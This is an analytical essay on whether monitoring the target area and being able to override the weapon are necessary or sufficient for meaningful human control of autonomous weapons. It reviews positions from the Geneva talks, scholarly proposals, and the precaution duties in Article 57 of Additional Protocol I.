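# Monitoring the environment and overriding the machine as tests of meaningful human control of weapons

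## What the two tests ask and where they come from

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, the crudest being the landmine. Ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles and active protection systems that defend vehicles against anti-tank rockets can also work this way. So can some loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle over an area until their sensors find a target, then dive into it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, identifies the core problem as the way these weapons are triggered. The surroundings set the weapon off, so the person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit,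 or when, or where.

Hardly anyone defends weapons wholly outside human control. The control that people should keep is usually called "meaningful human control", which means real rather than merely formal influence over each use of force. Governments disagree about what it requires. They have discussed it in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

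Two tests of meaningful human control recur in the argument. The first is whether a person monitors the environment when decisions are made, and the second is whether a person can override the machine's decisions.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a commander chooses a loitering munition to destroy tanks in a valley. During planning, the staff pick the search area and flight time, check the map for villages, and load a target profile, the set of sensor readings that will count as a tank. At activation, an operator launches the munition, which can then strike without further human approval. Its sensors detect a warm, moving object, and the software matches it to the profile (identification). Several objects match, and the software picks one (selection). The munition dives (engagement). Until impact, the only decision left is whether to let the dive continue.

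Each of these moments in an attack is a decision point, at which something is decided. People make the early decisions, but after the weapon is activated, its software can make the rest unless someone intervenes.

Lawyers disagree about where in this sequence the attack begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anyone in the area who fits the profile is in danger, detected or not. On their reading, a munition that circles for two hours is attacking the whole time, and its surroundings have to be monitored throughout. During that time, soldiers may leave a house, so that it stops being a military target, or a family may move in next door to a house that is still a military target.

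### Watching the surroundings

Monitoring the environment means that a person watches the target area for changes that bear on the attack, which is different from checking whether the machine works. An operator whose panel shows a healthy battery, a strong signal and a working sensor knows that the munition is in order, but not that a bus has pulled up beside the tank. She could see the bus through a camera over the valley, but not a fault in the matching software. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, ask for knowledge of both how the system is operating in its environment and whether it is functioning within appropriate parameters.

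One person may not be able to supply both. Boulanin and colleagues draw on work by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who found that a single operator cannot effectively follow the weapon's critical functions, the changing environment and the state of the system all at once. Murphy and Burke proposed a formula for the size of the crew:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of people needed, N_v the number of vehicles, N_p the number of payloads on them, and the extra one is a safety officer. A single aircraft with one payload needs three people, and four such aircraft need nine, which is far from the idea of one operator supervising a swarm.

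The watcher needs situational awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the valley, that is noticing the bus, realising that it carries passengers, not troops, and foreseeing that it will still be there when the munition arrives. This awareness depends largely on the watcher's view. A person on the spot or with live video sees the target and its surroundings, while a person at a radar screen sees symbols that mark where objects of a certain type are moving. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing paper by the British campaign group Article 36, gives the example of a weapon that searches for the engine heat of an armoured vehicle but could also match a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. A watcher who sees only the same heat reading can tell them apart no better than the software can.

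### What an override takes

An override is a human act that cancels, changes or stops a decision the machine has made. Deactivation is a broader term because it also includes a built-in timer ending a weapon's operation without human judgment at that moment.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compare two imaginary weapons. People set the initial limits for Weapon A, the weapon then selects a specific target, and nobody can recall it. Weapon B works the same way, except that the operator has a very limited time to veto the strike. Firlej and Taeihagh ask whether Weapon B is under human control, and they see the difficulty as setting out the conditions in which the operator can actually exercise her right, or duty, to override.

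Those conditions concern authority, information, time and technical means. The rules must allow this operator to stop this weapon, and she must know enough to see that she should. She must have enough time to notice, decide and act, and her command must reach the weapon and work. An override is effective only if she has all four before harm is done.

The technical requirements alone are demanding. Boulanin and colleagues list a communication link that can carry raw sensor data, sensors and a display that give the operator some view of the scene, and physical controls. They also include latency, the delay between the operator's decision and its execution, which can run from milliseconds to minutes. If a dive lasts eight seconds (an invented figure), the operator takes five to recognise the bus and the link adds four, her order to abort arrives a second after the explosion, even though she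 had the authority to give it.

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives a fictional case in which some of the conditions hold and others do not. A drone alerts its operators to a vehicle carrying enemy forces, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests authority to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating and has not answered. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The operator had the authority to refuse and, as far as the story goes, a working channel for doing so, but she ran short of time and perhaps of the information she needed to decide. The drone was also designed so that it could fire without an answer. Had its software treated silence as a refusal, the same hesitation would have prevented the strike.

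### Four combinations

Since watching and overriding are separate abilities, a weapon's users may have both, one or neither.

- Watching with override: an operator follows the camera feed from a loitering munition and can call off the dive. Most loitering munitions in service are meant to work under supervision of this general kind, according to Boulanin and colleagues.
- Watching without override: a crew fires a missile that has no data link while a separate drone films the target area. The crew sees the bus arrive and can do nothing about it.
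- Override without watching: Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, describes a person in a box whose screen shows a machine's suggestions and who has a yes button and a no button. The person can refuse any suggestion and has no grounds for refusing one.
- Neither: a commander fires a sensor-fused artillery round such as the German SMArt 155 into an area chosen shortly before launch. Its sensors search that area, and it strikes the first object that matches its settings. Nobody has any say over which object that is.

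The sensor-fused round may not be the worst of the four. Article 36 argued that a commander should be able to know what else in the search area is at risk if that area is small and fixed and the search is short. Scholars disagree about whether such limits can substitute for monitoring the environment and overriding the machine.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses an older vocabulary of humans in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American colonel John Boyd described. With a human in the loop, the machine needs a person's command to attack. Robotic sentry guns, for example, generally detect a target and then hand over to a control centre, where a person decides whether to fire. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it, as an air defence system can do in its automatic mode. With the human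 out of the loop, no person can step in. Weapon A is in this category, as is the sensor-fused round after launch.

The scheme sorts weapons by whose action is needed for an attack to go ahead or to stop, and leaves out what the person can see. Kakko's person in the box is in the loop, and so is someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on. Article 36 used the second example in 2013 to show that a place in the loop does not ensure meaningful control. Finer scales exist, but the three-way scheme remains common, and it lets governments agree on words while meaning different things. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. One thinks it requires informed approval of every action, another thinks it requires a power of veto, and the third thinks the original programming is enough.

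### From a campaign paper to a common demand

The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" before the phrase "meaningful human control" was in use. But Article 36 put meaningful human control at the centre of the debate, as Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge in *Filling the Empty Box*.

The group's first statement of the idea, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), was a reply to the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, had told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, though, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires on the strength of its own sensors. The ministry thought this would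 be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 answered that a bare promise of human control settles little, since some human will always set some parameters of a mission. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and named three requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
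- Action: a person must start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

None of these expressly mentions stopping an attack already under way. A person acts mostly at the start, by learning the context and initiating the attack.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly and became somewhat less precise. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

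Attention then moved towards what the operator sees and can stop. In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on military robots, gave the Geneva meeting its minimum conditions for meaningful human control. These conditions, which Crootof reproduces, plainly include both tests. A commander must have full situational awareness of the target area and be able to react to anything that has changed since planning. There must also be active thought, enough time for it, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

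Roff and Moyes's 2016 paper for the Geneva delegates starts from two premises: that force applied by a machine with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and that pressing a button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not real control either. From these premises the paper derives four elements of meaningful human control: predictable technology, accurate information about the context of use, timely action with a potential for timely intervention, and accountability. Intervention here is broader than a human override. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from a human or from another system or process, so an automatic cut-out could satisfy the wording without a person overriding the machine.

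The Red Cross took a similar position in ICRC (2022), which includes effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation, as well as limits on targets, duration and area.

A military objection probably contributed to this shift. Trabucco argues in her Modern War Institute article that a positive human act for every engagement would count as meaningful control but would cancel the advantage of an autonomous weapon. A person can still supervise a machine that begins engagements by itself, and stop it if necessary. Trabucco doubts that this is enough, because supervision falls short of the positive action that Article 36 first asked for.

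### Why the answer matters

Civilians are at risk because circumstances can change between activation and impact. A plan that was sound at launch can be wrong twenty minutes later, and if nobody is watching, or the watcher cannot intervene, the weapon strikes on assumptions that no longer hold. An override also allows restraint. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a weapon that fires whenever its readings match a target profile takes away the user's choice to hold fire, including out of mercy when the law would permit the shot, unless a supervisor has the time and means to intervene.

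Responsibility requires a sufficiently direct and close connection between what the user intended and what the weapon did, according to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*. Kakko supposes a person and a machine that each choose correctly 99 times in 100. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer the person, but someone has to answer for the wrong choice, and a machine cannot. This argument depends on the person actually being able to act. Crootof describes the uninformed button-pusher as a rubber stamp and a likely scapegoat. An override that people cannot use in practice would put them in the same position, and they would be blamed for strikes they could not have prevented.

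Armed forces have to weigh all this against speed. They let weapons fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would take too long, and Crootof sees the same pressure in cyber defence, where requiring human approval for every action would be a dangerous impediment. But commanders also have their own reasons to want control, including the safety of friendly troops and the need to change plans. Boulanin and colleagues report that military experts have told the Geneva meetings they see no use for a weapon that its users cannot control at all. It is harder for them to decide how much delay to accept in order to keep control.

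## Are watching and overriding necessary or sufficient for control?

Few people in this debate believe that being able to monitor the environment and override a weapon is enough to put the weapon under human control. They disagree much more about whether a weapon can be under control without these abilities. The dispute is largely about how much a person can decide before launch and how much the environment can change afterwards.

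### Five levels of control

Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), took a scale from research on how people supervise machinery and adapted it to weapons. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose 2014 conditions for meaningful control already included both tests. The scale has five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
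2. Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software picks a target and attacks with no human involvement.

Sharkey calls the first level ideal. He could accept the second if the person really deliberates about the targets on the list, but he worries about ranked lists because a hurried operator will tend to pick the top target. He rejects the other three levels.

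One campaigner against autonomous weapons rejects both level five and level three, where no attack begins until a person approves it. His objection to level three is psychological. People reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and slow reasoning takes attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. When people reason quickly, they settle ambiguous cases at once, ignore missing evidence and invent stories to explain what they see. An observer who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may mistake the rakes for rifles, or may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter without noticing the wolf hunting his goats. An operator who only approves the software's choices is especially prone to such errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it.

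A veto has the same weakness, and the operator has only a limited time to use it. An attack also goes ahead if the operator does nothing, which Sharkey argues undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians.

His five conditions for meaningful control, which largely restate the committee's, are awareness of the target area, the ability to react to changes, active thought, time to deliberate and a means of rapid abort. He therefore treats watching and overriding as necessary but not sufficient, because a person can see the target area and be able to abort the attack without actively thinking about it.

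Sharkey asks for full awareness when the attack starts, which leaves some doubt about timing. If an attack starts at activation, an operator who studies the valley carefully at launch meets that condition, even if the munition strikes two hours later. Only the ability to react to changes covers the time in between, and it must last until impact to be of much use.

Scholars also disagree about who has to be aware of the situation. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, treats situational awareness as necessary for lawful autonomy, whether a human, a machine or a combination of the two is acting. Sharkey insists that a human must have this awareness.

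### Matching the level to the mission

If control by veto is never acceptable, then a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision is unacceptable too. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider a uniform rule of this kind too restrictive in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), a report for Sharkey's own committee. They find the Dutch government's approach too permissive because it places human control at the planning stage and lets the weapon run unrestrained after that. They propose varying the level of control with the mission.

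Their starting point is what the human is for. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, derive three roles from the main objections to autonomous weapons:

- The fail-safe actor steps in when the weapon is about to break the law of war. This role answers the worry that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian harm.
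- The accountability attractor is someone who can answer for the attack. Without this role, commanders, programmers and manufacturers could each point to their own limited part in it.
- The moral agency enactor makes the decision about a person's life, body or property, so that no machine makes it.

They keep Sharkey's scale but change its fourth level. Where Sharkey gives the person a restricted time to veto, they describe a supervisor who "retains the power to override" the weapon's choices and abort the attack, and they mention no short deadline. This may partly explain why they can sometimes accept a level that he always rejects.

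They then attach the levels to missions through "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. By default a person must select the targets, at level one or two. States can agree on exceptions:

- If the targets are military objectives that people identified and mapped in advance, approval of the software's choice (level three) may be enough, because people made the targeting decisions during planning. The same applies to targets that turn up during a mission, if the setting is structured and a person confirms that there are no civilians or civilian objects in it.
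- If the weapon defends a site or vehicle with people in it, supervision with an override (level four) may be enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini name the American Phalanx gun, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, all of which shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or shells.
- If the weapon loiters, swarms or makes decisions by machine learning, its behaviour is harder to predict, and this counts strongly in favour of the higher levels.

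These rules allow no exception for level five. The loitering munition over the valley could suggest tanks as targets, but a person would have to choose which one to attack. The munition loiters and searches for targets that nobody has identified beforehand, and there are villages in the area.

Israel's Harpy NG shows why assessing control requires looking at the mission as well as the machine. The Harpy NG searches an area for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attacks without further human action. It is a fairly simple weapon, but it is poor at distinguishing between objects, and civilians can appear at any point during those hours. Iron Dome also engages targets automatically, but it has drawn far less objection because it fires at objects in the air.

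The scheme still depends partly on watching, though. If an exception requires a person to confirm that no civilians are present, somebody has to look, and the confirmation goes out of date. Requiring international agreement for exceptions stops governments from exempting their own weapons, but it also creates a political difficulty, because the strict default would apply even to the ship's gun until governments agree.

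### When a veto is only nominal

Firlej and Taeihagh imagine two weapons. Weapon A, which nobody can recall, is at level five of Sharkey's scale. Weapon B, whose operator has a very short time to veto the strike, is at level four. The veto is useful only if it changes which targets the weapon hits.

Suppose Weapon A and Weapon B each make 100 attacks and pick the wrong target in five of them. Weapon A hits all five wrong targets. Weapon B's operator recognises two of the mistakes and gets her order through in time to stop one, so Weapon B hits four. If the window is too short for her to stop any, Weapon B also hits all five, and her veto is nominal. The veto may even do harm if a commander relies on it and launches Weapon B near a village where he would never have sent Weapon A.

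More time does not always help. Kakko's person in a box, who sees only the machine's suggestions, could have an hour to consider each one and still have no grounds for refusing it. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a harder case, in which Weapon B is fighting an enemy's autonomous weapon and starts to attack things outside its original selection. The enemy weapon will stop only when it has destroyed its opponent, so halting Weapon B would end its mistakes but leave the operator's own side exposed. They ask which legal, ethical and technical criteria the operator should apply, and they found no specific guidance in American policy. Without such guidance, an operator may well not use her veto because she does not know when she is supposed to.

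Firlej and Taeihagh also separate control by design, which people build in before an engagement, from the "finger on the button", which someone can use during it. They describe the button as an insurance policy, which raises the question of whether a weapon with good enough design and planning needs one.

### A pilot who cannot see the target

Ordinary bombing often fails both tests. Merel Ekelhof described a routine mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives her own views. Her research on targeting drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

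An F-16 sets out at night, in cloud and heavy rain, to destroy a military compound. It carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves after release to a set of coordinates using satellite signals. The pilot has received a description of the compound, its coordinates, an aim point and a weather forecast. Collateral damage is estimated to be low as long as the crew follow certain precautions. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target, and when the risk to civilians is low, commanders commonly allow the strike without a further request for approval. The pilot mainly has to fly to where the bomb can reach the target. The bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the release switch. Realistically, the pilot sees neither the compound nor its surroundings, and does no legal analysis.

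If control requires the operator to watch the target area, this pilot did not have it. Ekelhof says pressing the switch could be seen as an uninformed decision, or as an informed one because the pilot expected a particular weapon to have a particular effect on a known target. She thinks asking about the pilot at all may be a mistake. Other people set the objectives, approved the target, estimated the harm and chose the weapon, and some of these decisions were made before anyone considered which weapon to use. In her view, control is distributed across the whole targeting process, and the question is whether the military organisation keeps control over the critical decisions.

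Supporters of the two tests can reply that a common practice is not necessarily a good one. Article 36's objection to pressing a button without awareness applies to pilots too. Amoroso and Tamburrini have a narrower reply, which seems better to me because it explains why the F-16 case is persuasive within limits.

People had chosen and examined this compound before take-off. Planning like this does little for targets of opportunity, which nobody has examined in advance, and Amoroso and Tamburrini think relying on such planning is deeply problematic where civilians are present.

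Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe an earlier version of this disagreement in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Roorda thinks that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures preserves control, while Asaro and O'Connell want a human decision close in time to every attack. The F-16 mission supports Roorda's view for fixed targets, but a bus could still stop at the compound's gate during the flight without the pilot knowing. The planners accepted that risk because they judged it to be low. Whether they were entitled to do so depends partly on the legal duty to cancel an attack when circumstances change.

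### Limits set before launch

Wood (2026) extends the case against necessity to weapons that find their own targets with nobody able to step in. Wood thinks a person can control such a weapon by restricting it beforehand.

Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users could set several limits, each of which would rule out some of the things that could go wrong. They could keep the weapon away from farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still deployed. They could confine it to a small area and have it switch itself off after an hour. They could also load a list of markings that identify what it must never attack, and require all its sensors to agree before it attacks, except the seismic sensor on soft ground, where even a tank causes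 little vibration.

Wood uses Sean Welsh's terms to distinguish the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that the weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies those rules. People need to be in the policy loop. If they understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, it extends their will, much as a grenade does.

Wood also accuses some campaigners of proposing a ban in disguise. If meaningful control requires direct human control over every individual attack, then a weapon that attacks by itself can never meet the requirement, whatever its users do. Many missile defences would also fail this standard, and Wood thinks it would cast doubt on anti-tank mines and long-range artillery as well. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions meet part of this objection, since they allow supervised missile defences. But they still reject level five, which amounts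 to a ban on weapons that nobody supervises, and they would presumably accept that description.

The weak point in Wood's argument is that it requires so little for meaningful control. Wood holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it but uses that control negligently. On this account, "meaningful" no longer distinguishes careful from reckless use, although Article 36 introduced the term to place requirements on the people using the weapon.

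Setting limits in advance fills two of Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles for human control. Whoever chose the limits can answer for them, and a person decided what kind of object to attack. But nobody can act as a fail-safe once the weapon is on its way. If a farmer decides to plough at night because rain is coming, nobody can notice and call off the attack. Wood accepts this and counts a mistaken strike on a bulldozer as a controlled use of the weapon, because the user knew the risk and took it. Wood also concedes that precautions must become more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. The argument is therefore much better suited to a one-hour mission in an empty area than to a nine-hour search by a Harpy NG.

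Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes human control as spread across a weapon's design and use. Engineers exercise it when they select training data and design the operator's screen, commanders when they set the area, duration and permitted targets, and operators when they guide, observe and stop the weapon. The essay argues that the commander's limits may be more effective than a last-minute intervention, which a poor interface can make "more symbolic than substantive". But it acknowledges that commanders rarely know fully how a weapon will perform or how its surroundings will change, and that only operators observe and stop the weapon. Earlier decisions by engineers and commanders can therefore reduce how often an operator needs to intervene, but they don't enable anyone else to intervene once the weapon is in use.

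### Command in place of control

Some military researchers prefer the term "meaningful human command". A commander is responsible for subordinates without watching everything they do, and these researchers want to treat machines similarly.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) starts with cases where watching does not work. A cyber defence can act too fast for anyone to follow, a swarm does too many things at once, and an underwater vehicle's ocean crossing may be so long and uneventful that its supervisor's attention drifts. For these cases Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The control directive would cover periods when people cannot intervene. It would describe the machine and its operating conditions, the missions and actions the commander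 authorises, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowed down for fast systems and sped up for slow ones, in order to deliberate at a human pace.

Devitt herself raises the main objection, which is that much evidence shows advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. They fail because decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and few conversations beforehand go deep enough to cover what happens. War is at least as hard to predict. She answers that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a set of functions and will not change their minds. This makes the machine more predictable, but not its surroundings. Her directive can also assign people near the machine to observe it and intervene where appropriate, so she keeps the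 two tests where people can meet them.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a different proposal. They build on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. They object on military grounds to constant observation and immediate intervention. Both depend on a continuous data link, which an enemy can jam, and both slow down a force trying to act faster than its opponent.

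A fictional story about an unarmed task illustrates the idea. An uncrewed ground vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report if its risk of detection rises or if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3%, so it carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

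Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as disciplined initiative, the independent action within the commander's purpose that armies want from good soldiers. This seems sensible for an ambulance. With a weapon, however, losing contact would give the machine more freedom just when nobody could stop it. The commander's approval also came after the vehicle had exceeded its limit, and a commander who reviewed a strike afterwards could not undo it. It would be safer for a weapon to hold fire when the link is lost, though some missions would fail as a result.

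The proposal's own requirements weaken the case against watching too. The vehicle must confirm its orders, report on its progress and ask for guidance when it reaches a limit, and communication is listed as a requirement three times. A commander who receives such reports is still monitoring, though less often, and still needs a communications link. So the proposal offers a way to reduce supervision, but it is a weaker argument for eliminating it.

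### Pressing a button without judging

The United States argued in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, that an operator's control is not sufficient. She might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon, yet exercise little or no judgment over the use of force if she is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. This is Sharkey's objection to level three in different words. It applies at least as strongly to a veto, since an operator with a veto can let a strike go ahead without pressing anything.

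Article 36 used a similar example to call for better human control, but the United States concluded that control was the wrong thing to ask for. It argued that the goal should be for force to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that automation can help with this. If software takes over the basic tasks, the operator has more time to understand the wider situation. The US paper's other example is a system that makes pilots safer by overriding them, taking over a fighter aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and handing it back once the danger has passed.

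The aircraft example is less helpful for targeting. Practically every pilot always wants to avoid flying into the ground, so the designers could make that decision in advance. But whether to attack a vehicle depends on who is inside, what is next to it and what has happened since the order. The American paper counts an attack on an authorised target as unintended if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for instance because the two sides have negotiated a ceasefire. Its remedy comes from the American directive on autonomous weapons, which requires a weapon to finish within the time its users intended, or else stop or ask for human input. That works if the ceasefire comes after the time limit, but if it comes ten minutes into a twenty-minute flight, someone has to learn of it and be able to recall the weapon.

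### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give more general reasons why a person in the loop may not be in control. She may be able to influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. She may have too little information or too few options. She may also be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or fail to appreciate what the system can do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that when machines work at a speed and scale far beyond human capabilities, involving a person does not guarantee that the person is effective.

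Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their alternative from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Adapted to machines, this gives two conditions, both of which they consider necessary:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
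- Tracing: it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains tracking as the machine's behaviour varying with its controllers' reasons. This differs from the usual engineering idea of control, in which an operator sends a command and the machine obeys. The commander in the valley has a reason not to hit a bus, and the munition tracks that reason if the arrival of a bus changes what the munition does. An operator who sees the bus and aborts the dive can bring about that change, and so, in principle, can software that recognises buses. Kakko's person in the box can press the no button, but his refusals have no connection with what is in front of the weapon, so they do not help it track anything. Tracing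 also fails in his case, unless someone else in the chain understood what the machine would do.

On this account, watching and overriding are ways of making a weapon respond to reasons, and other ways could replace them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition. They thought such weapons could not follow the reasoning that international law requires and were too inflexible to adjust to all the morally relevant features of their surroundings. These judgments are partly about technology, so better software could weaken them, especially the second.

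Wood rejects the tracking condition itself. In Wood's example, a thermostat keeps an office at the temperature the owner likes. A colleague with a medical condition visits, which gives the owner a moral reason to make the room warmer. The thermostat doesn't respond to this reason and lets the room cool. Wood says that the thermostat is still under the owner's control, and that the owner has forgotten a duty to the colleague. International law also doesn't require weapons to track reasons, because its requirements apply to the people who use them.

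The thermostat shows that people can control a device that cannot detect their reasons. The example is less convincing if the owner can set the thermostat only in the morning, a variation that Wood also considers. If the colleague then announces the visit at noon, the owner cannot warm the room, despite having forgotten nothing. Wood can say that the owner took that risk when setting the thermostat, but the visitor will still be cold. Only a thermostat that responds to visitors, or an owner who can change the setting later in the day, would have prevented this.

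## What the law of armed conflict asks of those who launch an attack

Wood's point that international law places its requirements on people leaves open what they must do once a weapon is on its way. That depends mostly on the rules on precautions in attack in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains these rules. It does not mention human control, but it requires attackers to check what they are attacking and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether this means that somebody must be able to watch the target area and stop the weapon.

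### The duties in Article 57

Four duties bear on monitoring and overriding:

- Constant care: armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements.
- Verification: those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- Choice of weapon: they must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
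- Cancellation: "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the duty of constant care has legal force of its own, and is not just a preamble to the other duties, because it covers more than attacks. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites a group of experts, including himself, who studied how the law applies to cyber operations. They interpreted "constant" as requiring situational awareness throughout an operation, not only during preparation. This is close to the monitoring test, although the experts were writing about computer networks and their interpretation does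 not bind states.

Verification requires commanders to use the most effective means reasonably available to them, according to Quéguiner, and to seek more information if they are in doubt. It does not require an army to own advanced reconnaissance equipment. Commanders need to know about the target's surroundings as well as the target, and they must update their information if time has passed since the planning. A commander who relies on yesterday's photograph of a valley when a reconnaissance drone is available has probably not done enough.

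Two incidents from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia show the duty to cancel in practice. On 14 April, NATO aircraft had attacked a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, more stable aircraft to look. Reports came back that the convoy contained both military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off the attack. In the second incident, a pilot had launched a weapon at an enemy radar when he noticed a church near it. He steered the weapon away, and it exploded in a wood.

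The duty applies to the people who carry out an attack as well as those who plan it. Quéguiner gives the example of a tank driver with orders to destroy a bridge who sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter under it. The driver cannot assume that the planners allowed for this and must at least hold fire until the civilians have left or his superiors have confirmed the order.

### Must somebody be able to stop the weapon?

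The NATO planners and the pilot could all look again and act on what they saw. With some weapons, nobody can.

On a broad reading of Article 57, the duty to cancel an attack assumes that someone can notice a change in circumstances and stop the weapon, so attackers have to arrange for this before they launch. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) comes close to this view. It treats the duty to cancel as evidence that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. It also says that autonomous weapons, except those that deactivate or destroy themselves, need to be designed so that users can monitor the circumstances and intervene in time.

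On a narrow reading, the duty binds only people who know about the change and can act on it. The words "becomes apparent" support this. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Brazil wanted to replace them with "if they perceive", and later said it understood "apparent" to mean becoming aware. The United Kingdom went further when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. Its declaration, reproduced in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, limits the duty to those with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". A roundtable speaker in IIHL (2021), a publication of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, also ties precautions to authority and practical capability, but accepts that precautions sometimes continue during the attack.

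Jensen says the duty to cancel lasts until the attack is launched, because nobody can call back a missile or a shell from a field gun. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote that the inability to abort after launch has been the essence of projectile weapons since someone first threw a rock in anger. If the law required attackers to be able to recall a weapon after launch, ordinary artillery would be unlawful, and states clearly do not consider it unlawful.

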